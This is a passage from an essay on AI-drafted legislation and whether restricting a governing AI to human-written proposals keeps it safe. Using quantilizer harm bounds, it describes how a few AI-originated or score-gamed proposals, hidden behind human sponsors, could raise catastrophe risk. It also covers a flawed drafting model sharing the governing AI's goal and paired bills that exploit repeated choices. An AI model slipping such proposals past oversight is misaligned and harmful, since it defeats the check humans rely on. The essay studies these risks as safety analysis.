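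According to the blog, for much of the postwar period members and staff first settled what they wanted from a tax bill in ordinary language. Ward Hussey, the House's chief tax drafter, then questioned the staff about consequences and alternatives before anyone wrote legal text. That order changed in the mid-1990s, when the House's tax committee began to require legal text before it debated a bill. With a chatbot, an office can have a finished text before anyone has settled much of what the bill should do. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* relays a similar concern from Politico's sources, that staff who let AI draft a bill no longer have to "learn the issue as deeply".

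If one of these staffers sends the office a chatbot's draft with a 30-day deadline in it, the lawyers will correct the citations and terminology. They may ask about the deadline, but a staffer who hasn't studied the issue has little reason to object to it, so it can easily stay in. The introduced bill would then contain a policy choice that came from the chatbot, but a detector would classify the text as human-written because House lawyers wrote the wording.

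Nobody knows how often legislative text is written with AI. Politico reported that no bill voted on by either chamber has turned out to be written entirely by AI, but many drafts never reach a vote. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024, the office prepared 30,494 bills, and members introduced 10,564.

Some legislators are open about using AI. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, published a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts and announced that an AI tool had helped. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026), the group built the tool to generate legislation that complies with the Byrd Rule, which limits what the Senate may pass by simple majority in a budget bill. Members are apparently prouder of using AI to meet a complicated procedural rule than of asking ChatGPT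 for a bill.

### Asking legislators and their staff

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves US state legislatures, has surveyed legislative staff about AI. *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by State Legislatures* (Clark, 2024) presented the first results in April 2024. The share of staff who said they used AI tools in legislative work rose from 20 percent that year to 44 percent in 2025, according to Pluribus News (2025).

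NCSL's Will Clark thinks the true figure is probably higher, since the survey only counts people who are "willing to admit that they're using this". McNally quotes him in *A State of the Art Welcome* and adds that the share of offices with a formal AI policy rose only from 20 to 23.5 percent over the same year. Some of the increase in use may also have happened without anyone deciding to use AI. Chelsea Canada (2025), in *AI Regulation and AI Government Use*, told Vermont legislators that software companies were adding generative AI to programs that legislatures already used. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence in a word processor might reasonably answer either yes or no when asked whether they use AI.

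A yes in such a survey can cover many different uses of AI. In early 2026, several Kansas lawmakers told the Kansas News Service that they used chatbots to summarise bills before a vote or explain unfamiliar subjects (KMUW, *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse*). Sean Willcott, a Republican, had used AI to help write his remarks to a committee about AI. Nick Hoheisel, also a Republican, pastes in language from a bill and asks which other states have it on the books. None of these uses is bill drafting. Some of them are due to a lack of time, as the Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days in February.

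### Who had the idea?

Together, the counts are strong evidence that AI wording has become common in congressional tributes, and they indicate that it appears in several percent of the longer Swedish motions. They provide much less evidence about the operative text of bills. They also do not show who thought of any of the proposals, and a better detector would not show that either.

Suvanto and colleagues trained their program to detect AI wording. To make each AI text in the training data, they had Gemini reduce a human text to its main points, and a model then wrote it out again. The program learned to label these texts AI-written, which was correct for their wording, even though the ideas in all of them were human. A Swedish member who knows exactly what she wants and asks a chatbot to write it up would produce the same kind of text.

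AI can also influence a bill without supplying its wording. Monique Priestley, a Democrat in the Vermont House of Representatives, used AI tools to research how other states protect the personal data they hold. The tools pointed her to California's approach. She asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, whether it had been involved, and then introduced the State Information Practices Act, a bill based on the California model. She described this to McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, as an example of responsible use, and it seems to be one. People in California wrote the law she followed, so a detector might find no AI wording in her bill. But AI influenced which law she followed, and without it she might have introduced a different bill or none.

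One survey comes a little closer to measuring that kind of influence. The consultancy Penta Group asked 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff what shapes their thinking, and 27 percent said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025, according to an Axios report quoted in Currier (2026). But the sample includes people in federal agencies who never introduce a bill, and having a perspective on a topic is very different from making a proposal. The survey could also miss someone who got an idea from a chatbot, discussed it with colleagues for six months and now sincerely remembers it as her own.

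## When does a proposal drafted with AI still count as human?

A legislator who picked up an idea from a chatbot, spent six months on it and now sincerely calls it her own has done most of what people expect of a sponsor. She can explain the bill, she wants it to pass, and she will take the blame if it goes wrong. But she did not think of it, and perhaps no other human did either. Whether her bill counts as a human proposal depends on which of these things matter, so it helps to test for each one separately:

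- A human had the idea. Somebody thought of dealing with the problem in this way before a machine suggested it.
- A human settled the content. Somebody decided on the provisions that affect people, such as amounts, deadlines and exceptions.
- A human considered alternatives. Somebody compared the proposal with at least one other serious option, which could be leaving the law alone.
- The sponsor understands the text. She could tell a colleague what each provision does and whom it affects.
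- The sponsor endorses it. She wants these provisions to become law, and would have struck out any that she disagreed with.
- The sponsor answers for it. She takes questions and criticism in public, and voters can hold the result against her.

Any human can pass the tests of idea, content and alternatives, even a lobbyist the sponsor has never met. The sponsor must pass the other three herself. None of the six tests is about wording, so a member who has worked out a policy and uses a chatbot only to write it up can pass them all, although an AI detector would rightly flag her text.

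### From corrected grammar to an unread signature

In the mildest case, a chatbot corrects the grammar of a bill that a member has written. This makes the bill no less human unless a correction changes its legal effect. If the chatbot replaces "may" with "shall", for example, it turns a power into a duty, and if nobody notices, no human decided on that provision.

The rule that Rosário requested, a ban on charging customers for stolen water meters, qualifies as human almost as easily. He had the idea, put it in his prompt and knew what the ban would do. The published accounts don't mention any alternatives he considered, such as meters that are harder to steal.

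In the same ordinance, however, ChatGPT added the waiver of the water bill for customers whose new meter arrives late, and Rosário first learned of it from the reply. He liked it and kept it, so he endorsed it, and he has answered for it since. He also understood it well enough to explain it to a constituent, but he could hardly have known what it would cost, because the water department had never answered his request for help.

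A member can also ask a chatbot for the idea itself. Suppose she asks what to propose this session, gets ten suggestions and picks a levy on empty shops. She has compared ten options, which is more than many sponsors do, but the chatbot supplied all of them and she can't weigh any it left out. The human-proposed restriction requires a governing AI to choose from proposals that humans wrote. Her levy could go to the governing AI as a human proposal, even though she chose it from a list that an AI wrote.

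Some sponsors don't even choose what they propose. For example, an aide might ask a chatbot for a bill on rural broadband, and the member might sign it unread because he trusts the aide. He will still have to answer for the bill, but his endorsement is a formality because he can't want provisions he doesn't know about.

When a lobbyist drafts a bill, the sponsor may contribute just as little, but humans do the work. Suppose the lock manufacturers' lawyers write a bill on landlords' locks. They come up with the idea and settle every clause, probably after comparing several versions to see which would sell the most locks. The bill passes the tests of idea and content, which the waiver fails, though most voters would much prefer the waiver. This assumes that the lawyers wrote the bill themselves. Monique Priestley, the Vermont representative, told McQue that policy staff worry about lobbyists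 using AI to draft amendments for committees, though she knew of no example.

| Case | Human had the idea | Human settled the content | Human considered alternatives | Sponsor understands | Sponsor endorses | Sponsor answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI corrects grammar | Yes | Yes, unless a correction alters the law | Depends on the member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The rule Rosário requested | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
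| The waiver ChatGPT added | No | No | Unknown | The rule, but not its cost | Yes | Yes |
| One of ten AI suggestions | No | Only by picking | Yes, but only the AI's | If she studies it | Yes | Yes |
| AI-drafted bill, signed unread | Only the subject | No | No | No | In name only | Yes |
| Lobbyist's draft | Yes, the lobbyist | Yes, the lobbyist's lawyers | Probably, the lobbyist | If she studies it | Yes | Yes |

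Every sponsor in the table answers for the bill, so a legislature that asked for nothing else would accept all six.

### The argument that endorsement is enough

Many legislators would find six tests excessive and would settle for the sponsor's endorsement. Their argument goes like this:

1. Sponsors have always taken ideas and wording from staff, lobbyists and other cities' laws.
2. Nobody thinks this makes a bill any less the sponsor's, as long as she endorses it.
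3. A chatbot is one more drafter, and it doesn't differ from the others in any way that matters here.
4. So a bill that a chatbot drafted is the sponsor's, as long as she endorses it.
5. The sponsor is human, so the bill is a human proposal.

Few people mind that sponsors rely on others to draft bills, though voters do complain when they learn that an industry wrote one. They mostly complain about whose interests the bill serves, and they still blame the sponsor for introducing it, so they treat the bill as hers.

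Rosário and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, both compare chatbots to human drafters. Councillors copy other cities' laws, and in Rosário's view ChatGPT does much the same with laws already online. Calo is more interested in how drafts are reviewed. He told McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might be an improvement on some of them. Senior staff and eventually the members vet the first drafts, so there are plenty of chances to change or drop a bad one.

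Neither version fits the water-meter ordinance very well. A councillor who copies a law knows which city it came from and can call someone there. ChatGPT composed the waiver from patterns in a large amount of text and named no city, so Rosário had nobody to call. As for vetting, the council's drafting section improved the bill considerably, but its staff worked mainly on the legal form and left the policy to Rosário. He apparently filed the text before anyone in his office had read it to the end.

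The bigger problem is the step from "the sponsor's bill" to "a human proposal". When every drafter was human, a human had originated every bill a sponsor adopted, so nobody needed to distinguish adopting a bill from originating it. The premises about staff and lobbyists establish only that adopting a bill makes it the sponsor's. A member who endorses a chatbot's bill makes it hers, as she would a lobbyist's, but endorsing it doesn't make her the person who thought of it, and there may be no such person.

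### Is a chatbot just one more drafter?

One problem with comparing chatbots to older drafters is that a few chatbots serve nearly everybody, whereas each office has different interns, who make different mistakes. Both chambers of Congress have cleared Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House has also cleared Claude, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*.

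Suppose one human drafter in a hundred would include a certain harmful clause, and sponsors overlook it one time in twenty. In 10,000 bills by different drafters, the clause appears about 100 times and sponsors miss it in about five. If all 10,000 sponsors use a chatbot that always includes the clause, they miss it in about 500 bills, even though they read just as carefully.

Defenders of endorsement can reply that uniformity is not new. Lobbies take one model bill to many legislatures, cities copy each other, and every sponsor can still strike the clause out. This is a good reply about ownership, since all 500 bills still belong to their sponsors. But the number of sponsors is poor evidence for the clause, because 500 members who left the same default in place have not made 500 separate judgements. The pattern is also harder to notice. Opponents of a model bill can compare the texts and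 look for the lobby behind them, while a chatbot may word the same clause differently every time.

Calo told McQue he worries that, because language models learn from existing laws, legislators who want to improve on past practice may end up conforming to it. That would be a drawback for a legislature, but it would be useful to somebody who wants a menu of familiar policies, if the models did it reliably.

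Another difference is that people can question or dismiss a human drafter. The Philadelphia Inquirer points out that a member of Congress can summon or fire a speechwriter, while chatbots are products of companies that Congress is supposed to regulate. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who runs the consultancy Good Tech Advisory, told McQue that nobody can hold an AI to account, because it can't explain why it chose its words.

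Voters can dismiss a member over a chatbot's draft, just as they could over a speechwriter's, and an office that dislikes its chatbot can cancel the subscription. But people question drafters to find out why a provision is in the bill, as well as to assign blame. If an aide had chosen the 30-day deadline in Porto Alegre, a councillor could have asked her about it. She might have said that the crews usually need three weeks, or that she had guessed, and either answer would have helped. ChatGPT can also give a plausible reason, but it composes that reason on request, and the reason may have nothing to do with how the number got into the text.

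Politico's sources also worry, according to Engadget, that staff who let AI draft a bill never study the issue as closely as they would have if they had written it themselves. A sponsor who depends on those staff will understand the issue less too.

But drafting was never the only way to learn about a subject. For generations, members have left the legal writing to professional drafters, and many of those members knew their subjects very well. A member who saves time on drafting could spend it reading or talking to the people a bill affects. Priestley seems to work roughly this way. She uses chatbots to research, brainstorm and develop proposals, then checks the result with another person.

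South Dakota legislators have no full-time staff, and Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator there, uses AI for almost everything, including policy research and writing legislation, according to a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Without a chatbot, she might do very little research. Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, fears that policymakers will trust AI answers because they are fast and polished, and because the tools seldom indicate how uncertain their answers are. A sponsor without staff who relies on those answers may feel well informed and see no need to read further.

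Of the three objections, this one weakens the endorsement argument most, even if we accept that argument's premises. Someone who doesn't know that a bill contains a negligence exception can endorse its title and general aim, but not the exception.

Under current US House guidance, staff may use AI to help write a bill but not to finalise legislation, so a human has to finish the text. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, has a similar policy for final products such as floor speeches, and her office holds unannounced spot checks. But requiring a human to finish the text would not have changed much in Porto Alegre, where human drafters revised the whole bill after ChatGPT drafted it and the waiver stayed in.

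### What copyright law would decide

The US Copyright Office has considered a version of the endorsement argument and rejected it. Its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that, with current technology, prompts alone do not make someone the author of an AI system's output, because prompts convey ideas and the system determines how to express them. As a demonstration, the Office's staff asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The picture matched the request, but the staff had not specified the cat's breed or pose, or asked for the human hand that held the newspaper.

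Some commenters told the Office they thought users become authors by accepting a result, a theory known as authorship by adoption. One compared a user who keeps revising her prompt to a painter who keeps reworking a canvas until it matches his vision. The Authors Guild compared her instead to someone who spins a roulette wheel until she likes the number. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, gave the example of a person who goes to a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset with trees in the distance, and finds a painting that fits. He argued that finding the painting doesn't make that person its painter. The Office agreed that choosing an output does not make anyone its author.

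The U.S. Copyright Office has no authority over a Brazilian ordinance, but its reasoning applies easily. Rosário's one-sentence prompt conveyed an idea and ChatGPT wrote the eight articles, so he is not their author. Keeping the waiver only meant that he adopted it. The staff of the council's drafting section have a better claim to authorship than he does, because they recast the whole text and the Office protects creative changes that humans make to AI output.

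The Office can also separate the human part of a work from the rest. When the artist Kris Kashtanova fed a hand-made drawing into an AI system and got back a realistic picture, the Office registered the picture, but only for the parts of the drawing still visible in it. A legislature could similarly label the human parts of a bill, clause by clause.

However, copyright is a poor test of who originated a policy, because it protects expression, not ideas. A member who worked out every detail of a policy but let a chatbot write the bill would not be the author of the text, while a member who asked a chatbot for ten ideas and wrote up one herself would be, because the Office sees no problem with using AI to brainstorm.

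A sponsor who uses human drafters doesn't become an author either. In a dispute over a commissioned sculpture, a federal appeals court held that ordering the work and giving detailed directions did not make the client its author. A sponsor who sends instructions to a legislature's lawyers is in much the same position as that client. Her case differs from AI drafting because her bill has a human author, and the Office notes that someone who hires a human artist can oversee and understand what the artist contributes.

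A court may still take a different view of prompting. An artist named Allen is suing because the U.S. Copyright Office would not register a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney and then edited. The Office (2026) told the court that Midjourney generated an array of images and Allen selected his favourite. Allen objects that photographers get copyright even when chance plays a part in the result, according to *Copyrighting AI and Art* by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The case was still pending in late May 2026 (Faegre Drinker, *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?*, 2026).

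### What patent law would decide

Patent law comes closer to testing where an idea came from. The US patent office currently applies its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which replaced a 2024 version. Under this guidance, an inventor is a human who conceived the invention, whether or not she used AI. She must have settled on one definite way of solving the problem. A general goal is not enough, and the idea must be clear enough that somebody with ordinary skill could build the invention without extensive research.

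Rosário's ban on charges meets this standard. He had a particular rule in mind, and any competent drafter could have turned his sentence into legal text. If he had only asked ChatGPT to do something about stolen meters, he would have had a goal but no conception. The waiver and the 30-day deadline don't meet the standard, because he hadn't thought of either until he read the reply. An inventor must also have known every element of what she claims, so Rosário could claim the ban but not the whole ordinance.

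Rosário might object that he did form a complete idea of the waiver when he read about it. The guidance slightly supports this. It classes AI systems with laboratory equipment, as tools that may "generate ideas" for the human who conceives the invention, and it sets no limit on how much of the idea a tool may generate. But the rule for new plant varieties is against him. To patent a plant, an inventor must have contributed to its creation, not just noticed that it was special and propagated it, and Rosário just noticed that the waiver was a good idea and put it in a bill.

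The patent office would probably never find out, though. It generally presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. A human colleague left off the form has good reason to complain, but a chatbot doesn't. So an examiner who sees a human name on an AI's invention has much the same trouble telling where it came from as a citizen who sees a councillor's name on an ordinance.

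### What meaningful human control would require

The third comparison comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments want humans to keep "meaningful" control over the use of force. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions for such control, which they think also apply outside the military. They don't consider human involvement sufficient. Somebody who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is involved but has little control, and the same is true of a member who signs whatever his aide puts in front of him.

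Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of humans and to the relevant facts, so that it would have behaved differently if those had been different. They illustrate it with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. The software did very well, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

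Their tracing condition requires that at least one human who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may hold her responsible for those effects.

In Porto Alegre, the system would be Rosário's office, ChatGPT and the council's staff together. The ban on charges tracks his reasons, because if he had asked for customers to pay half, ChatGPT would almost certainly have written that. The waiver also tracks his reasons if he would have deleted it had he thought it a bad idea, and his comments suggest that he would have.

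The 30-day deadline, which ChatGPT may have picked up from other Brazilian laws, is more like the snow. The deadline may be reasonable, but if so, that is partly luck, because nothing in Rosário's exchange with ChatGPT would have changed it if the water department's crews had needed 60 days.

Rosário probably meets the tracing condition. He certainly understood that others might react to his use of ChatGPT, since he kept quiet about it for that reason. He understood the system itself less well. He described it as consulting a database of laws, and his office missed that it had run into its length limit. But he was in a position to know better, and the text was short enough for him to work out most of its effects.

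A larger legislature could easily fail the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military case in which the programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders. The commanders accept it but overestimate the weapon, so no one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. In Congress, a drafting lawyer may see what is wrong with a bill drafted by a chatbot but take no position on policy, while the sponsor answers for the policy but overestimates the draft.

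Neither condition requires a human to have thought of the policy. A sponsor who took one of ten AI suggestions, studied it properly and changed whatever she disliked could satisfy both.

### Different purposes need different tests

These institutions give different verdicts on the waiver because they serve different purposes. Copyright and patent law determine who gets exclusive rights to a text or an invention, while meaningful control is supposed to keep somebody responsible. People who want an AI's policies to be human-proposed also have several purposes, and no single test serves all of them.

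Accountability requires a sponsor who answers for the proposal. A member who signs a proposal without reading it meets this test, and should, because otherwise members could escape blame by not reading their bills. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. He can't blame the coin, because he knew he was relying on chance. Likewise, a member who relies on a chatbot without checking its work can't blame the chatbot.

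To be legitimate, a proposal also needs a sponsor who understands and endorses it. If the people's representatives don't know what they are proposing, the public can blame them but is hardly governing itself. It also helps if the sponsor considers alternatives, because her endorsement means little if the only option she saw came from a chatbot.

People can disagree about whether legitimacy also requires the idea to come from a human. Suppose the residents of a town read an AI's plan for their bus routes, argue about it for a month, change half of it and adopt the rest. It seems odd to say that they have not governed themselves. But some people care where a proposal came from, and Rosário expected his colleagues to care. If the residents would have wanted to know that an AI wrote the plan and nobody told them, their approval gives it less legitimacy.

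The safety argument requires both the idea and the content of a proposal to come from humans, because it relies on the kinds of policy that humans tend to think of. A sponsor's endorsement can't replace that. She may well reject an AI's proposal if she can see that it is dangerous, but she is much less likely to stop one that looks good to her and has a flaw she doesn't recognise. A human general idea isn't enough either, since an ordinary bill about water meters can contain a provision that no human thought of.

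This leads to some uncomfortable classifications. For safety purposes, the lock manufacturers' self-serving bill counts as a human proposal, but the waiver does not, even though Rosário liked it and the whole council voted for it.

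## What does hidden AI drafting do to the safety argument?

If a proposal with a human sponsor can still contain an AI's policy, a menu of 1,000 supposedly human proposals may well include a few that an AI thought of. Whether those few matter depends on what they are like and on how the governing AI chooses from the menu. The quantilizer is the best place to start, because Taylor proved a limit on how much harm it can do.

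### The limit when every proposal is human

Carey gives Taylor's full definition. The designers choose a fraction q, a score for ranking the options, and a base distribution D that gives each option a probability. The quantilizer works down the ranking until the options it has passed have a total probability of q. It then draws one of them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. With 1,000 equally likely proposals and q = 5%, it draws from the top 50. If q is 100%, it picks a random proposal, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

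An option in the pool becomes 1/q times as likely as it was under D, here 20 times, and the rest drop to zero. The limit on harm follows from this. Let c(a) stand for the harm that option a would do, which is never less than zero, and let C stand for the average harm of an option drawn from D. Then:

1. The quantilizer picks option a with a probability of at most D(a)/q.
2. Its expected harm is the sum, over all options, of probability times harm, so it is at most the sum of D(a) × c(a)/q.
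3. The sum of D(a) × c(a) is C, so the expected harm is at most C/q.

In MIRI's example, drawing from the top 10 percent does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as following the base distribution, and drawing from the top 1 percent does at most 100 times as much.

The proof doesn't use any information about which options are harmful or what is wrong with the score. The designers only have to be right that harm is rare under D.

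For illustration, we can assume that one human proposal in a thousand would be a catastrophe. If a catastrophe counts as a harm of 1 and everything else as 0, C is 0.001, and with q = 5% the risk is at most 0.001/0.05, or 2 percent. Counting proposals gives the same answer, because the menu contains one catastrophic proposal, and if it ranks in the top 50, the quantilizer will draw it one time in 50.

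### Ten proposals in a thousand

Now let an AI originate a share ε of the menu, the contamination share, while the designers believe that every proposal is human. Write C_H for the average harm of the human proposals and C_A for that of the AI's. The average harm of the whole menu is (1 − ε)C_H + εC_A, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most

((1 − ε)C_H + εC_A) / q

In the worst case, all the AI's proposals are catastrophic, so C_A is 1. If ten of the 1,000 proposals are the AI's, ε is 1 percent. The average harm is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or 0.01099, and dividing it by 0.05 gives about 22 percent. The designers would still calculate 2 percent, because all 1,000 proposals carry human names.

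The actual risk depends on how the AI's proposals score. If they all rank at the bottom, the quantilizer never draws them. If they score highest, they make up a share ε/q of the pool it draws from, and they fill the pool when ε = q.

| AI-originated proposals out of 1,000 | Share of the pool if they score highest | Upper limit on the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 4% |
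| 10 | 20% | 22% |
| 25 | 50% | 52% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% |

(For fifty proposals the formula gives slightly more than 100 percent, which just means that it no longer guarantees anything.)

A maximiser does much worse than a quantilizer, since it will pick a single AI proposal if that proposal scores highest. The restriction to human proposals doesn't require a quantilizer, so a governing AI could obey it and still have no protection against that one proposal.

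The designers could choose a larger q. At q = 20 percent the pool contains 200 proposals, and ten bad ones raise the limit only to about 5.5 percent. But the chosen policies would be more ordinary, and the point of a governing AI is to get better ones. Ten catastrophic proposals would also still multiply the limit by eleven, whatever q is. Even with a lottery over the whole menu, the risk would rise from 0.1 percent to 1.1 percent. A better selection method won't solve this by itself because, as MIRI notes, quantilization is already the best strategy among those with this kind of limit on harm.

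Very little contamination is therefore tolerable. To keep the AI's addition to the risk below one percentage point at q = 5%, ε would have to stay below 0.05%, or one proposal in 2,000.

A fixed number of bad proposals makes up a smaller share of a longer list. Members of the US House introduced 10,564 bills in 2023 and 2024, so ten bad bills would make up less than 2 percent of a pool of the top 528. But an AI that can write ten bills can write 528 with little more effort, and would only need to find sponsors for them.

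### When contamination is harmless

The worst case is far from typical. If an AI's proposals do the same harm on average as human ones, C_A equals C_H and the formula reduces to C_H/q, however large ε is. This will usually hold when a chatbot only writes up a human's policy. Porto Alegre's ban on charging for stolen water meters would have carried the same risk if Rosário had written all of it himself.

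Chatbots also add content of their own, but ordinary additions do limited damage. If 300 of the 1,000 proposals came from chatbots and were twice as likely to be catastrophic as human ones, the limit would rise from 2 percent to 2.6 percent. Ten proposals of the worst kind would raise it far more than those 300, so the amount of AI text in a parliament is a poor guide to the danger. Suvanto and colleagues' program flagged 6.5 percent of longer Swedish motions, but that figure measures wording and can't be used as ε in the formula.

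Most of the danger comes from proposals that a person or an AI has selected to score well. Taylor's blog post *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) explains why. A quantilizer assumes that the score tends to match an option's true value on average across the base distribution. This assumption is fair when proposers have never seen the score, because they can't exploit its flaws. It fails if an AI writes a million drafts, scores them all and submits the best ten. Some of those ten may be excellent, but others will be there because the score overrates them.

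Ten such drafts on a menu of 1,000 hardly change the typical gap between score and value, but they can greatly change the largest gaps. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* that the size of the rare, extreme gaps is critical. When the gaps have a long tail, meaning very large ones are not vanishingly rare, optimising the measure can work against the goal.

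Testing the score beforehand may not reveal the problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes an error that looks small on tested examples from one that is known to be small for every available policy. If the score were never off by more than 3 points on any option, the highest-scoring option would be at most 6 points worse than the best, because the score could overrate the chosen option by 3 and underrate the best by 3. But a test on 200 past laws shows only how far off the score is for laws like those, and the drafts an AI selects may be very different.

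Selection doesn't require a hostile AI. A legislator who wants her bill adopted could ask a chatbot for the version the governing AI will rank highest, and she might consider this good drafting.

Taylor describes a precaution in which the system does nothing unless the guaranteed value of a choice is above zero. For a government, doing nothing would mean leaving the law alone. Hidden selection also undermines this precaution, because designers who think ε is zero will overestimate the guarantee and may let the system act when it should do nothing.

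### What one added clause can do

A bill on a familiar subject can still contain an unusual clause. Suppose a legislator sends a routine bill to modernise police records to the governing AI from the earlier example, which scores policies by recorded crime. A chatbot has added a clause requiring victims to report a theft in person within 24 hours. Many victims would miss the deadline, so recorded crime would fall and the bill would rank much higher. ChatGPT's draft in Porto Alegre also told owners to report a theft immediately. That requirement did no obvious harm there, but a score based on recorded thefts would have rewarded it.

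The error can be larger than it seems. If one human proposal in 100 is about police records, and one in a million of those contains such a clause, humans propose the complete bill once in 100 million proposals. A quantilizer with q = 5% and an accurate base distribution would choose it at most once in five million draws. If the quantilizer instead drew from a menu of 1,000 equally weighted entries that included the bill, it could choose it once in 50 draws.

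Anyone who checked only the bill's subject would accept it as an ordinary human proposal. Someone who read every clause would have a good chance of spotting the 24-hour deadline, because the rule is strange and its effect is easy to guess. A small change to the definition of taxable income would be harder to catch.

### Would an aligned AI exploit this?

A properly aligned AI, one whose goals match those of the people it serves, would never propose a catastrophe, and its proposals might even make the whole set safer. If half the proposals came from such an AI, the limit in the example would fall from 2 percent to 1 percent.

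But people would adopt the restriction in case they were wrong about this. Suppose they are 90 percent confident that the AI's proposals are as safe as human ones, and think there is a 10 percent chance that it has slipped in ten catastrophes. The risk is 2 percent in the first case and 22 percent in the second, so the weighted average is 4 percent, twice the risk they thought they had accepted.

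The two failures may also occur together. The restriction matters most when the governing AI has a flawed goal. If the same model, or a closely related one, also drafts bills for legislators, its drafts will probably reflect the same flaw, and the menu will be worst just when people depend on it. An AI that sincerely believed in its score would do this without intending to deceive.

### Humans propose catastrophes too

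Human governments have caused famines, so a purely human menu isn't safe either. The formula includes this risk as C_H, but the example makes it look too small because the 2 percent limit applies to a single choice. If 50 separate choices each carried a 2 percent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 64 percent.

If human proposals were that dangerous, the restriction would be a poor safeguard even on a clean menu, so its supporters must think C_H is much lower. If C_H is one in a million, a clean menu has a limit of 0.002 percent, and ten catastrophic AI proposals raise that limit to 20 percent, about ten thousand times as much. So the safer human proposals are, the more protection hidden AI proposals can remove.

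Humans can also write bills to exploit the governing AI's ranking of policies. Lobbyists who knew how the ranking worked would surely try, and the restriction would let their bills through because the lobbyists are human. I think this is the strongest part of the objection, although AI makes it much easier to search through a million drafts.

Contamination worsens weaknesses that quantilizers already have, such as the problem with repeated games that MIRI warned about. If humans propose each of two bills once in a thousand proposals, they propose both about once in a million pairs. A quantilizer with q = 5% can choose each bill 2% of the time, so it can choose both once in 2,500 pairs, 400 times as often. One bill might give an agency emergency spending powers and the other abolish its auditor, and either could be survivable alone. A proposer who planned the combination would only need to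 get two ordinary-looking bills in among the proposals.

The argument is also weak for policies with very large effects. People may propose risky policies whose huge unscored benefits make up for their huge unscored harms. A quantilizer may keep the harms but lose the benefits. The limit C/q still holds, since it counts only harms, but C may be so large that the limit is useless. Carey gives a version of the guarantee that allows for unscored benefits up to some maximum c. At q = 5%, it deducts an extra 19 times c from the guaranteed performance. With no maximum, the quantilizer has no guarantee, though picking a human proposal at random still does.

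MIRI also discusses whether a cautious AI might hand its decisions to a maximiser. A quantilizer would avoid that if its base distribution gave the action a very low probability, which was a reasonable hope in 2015. Since then, Albania has appointed an AI minister and the United Arab Emirates an AI Cabinet adviser, so a set of current human proposals could easily include handing more decisions to AI.

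*Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than something people could build in practice. It is still a generous test of the restriction to human proposals, because a maximiser choosing from the same proposals has less protection.

### Freezing the menu before ChatGPT

The simplest way to get ε close to zero is to freeze the menu at a date before AI drafting, say the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Legislatures have large archives of earlier bills, motions and amendments. Hardly any of those texts can contain a language model's ideas, and nobody wrote them to please a governing AI. The designers would have to use copies that archivists stored at the time, because the date on a document can be misleading, as it is on the Porto Alegre bill.

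This could work well for slow-moving subjects. Cities were already proposing every plausible kind of parking charge in 2022, and a formula that humans fixed in advance could adjust the amounts for inflation.

An archive of old proposals works badly for anything new. It would contain little about generative AI, which Finegold tried to regulate with a bill in 2023, and nothing written for an emergency that begins in 2030. Somebody would have to adapt an old proposal by changing its definitions, deadlines and exceptions. Those changes can make a familiar bill dangerous, and the person making them might well use a chatbot.

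Old proposals can become unsafe without any change to their text. Closing a reserve power station might have been a survivable mistake in 2022 but a disaster after the rest of the grid had changed. A frozen menu also keeps its bad proposals until somebody removes them, and the AI could pick one before then. Freezing the menu would prevent living citizens from proposing anything, which is a serious drawback if the restriction is partly meant to give the AI's policies some legitimacy.

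A freeze is therefore a good option for routine matters and a poor one for a whole government.

### Training a model of human proposers

The designers could keep a frozen menu current by training a model on the old proposals to predict what the same people would propose today. The governing AI would then have to stay close to the model's predictions. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found a serious problem with this kind of arrangement in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

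Chatbot developers already do something similar. They train a model to predict human text, then reward it for good answers and penalise it for drifting too far from the original model. They usually measure drift with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the new and old models give to the same behaviour. If the original model would do something one time in 22,000, a new model that does it every time has drifted by about 10 nats, the unit of this measure. A quantilizer is a similar but stricter method, and with q = 5% it never drifts more than about 3 nats.

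An AI can stay close to a model of humans and still act unlike humans. In a situation unlike anything in its data, a careful model gives some probability to things people would never do. It gives more of that probability to behaviour that is simple to describe, and "get the highest score" is very simple. Cohen and colleagues prove that an AI can wait for some simple, unprecedented event and then follow a plan that nearly maximises its score, while its KL divergence from the model stays small, even if the humans in the data would never have acted that way.

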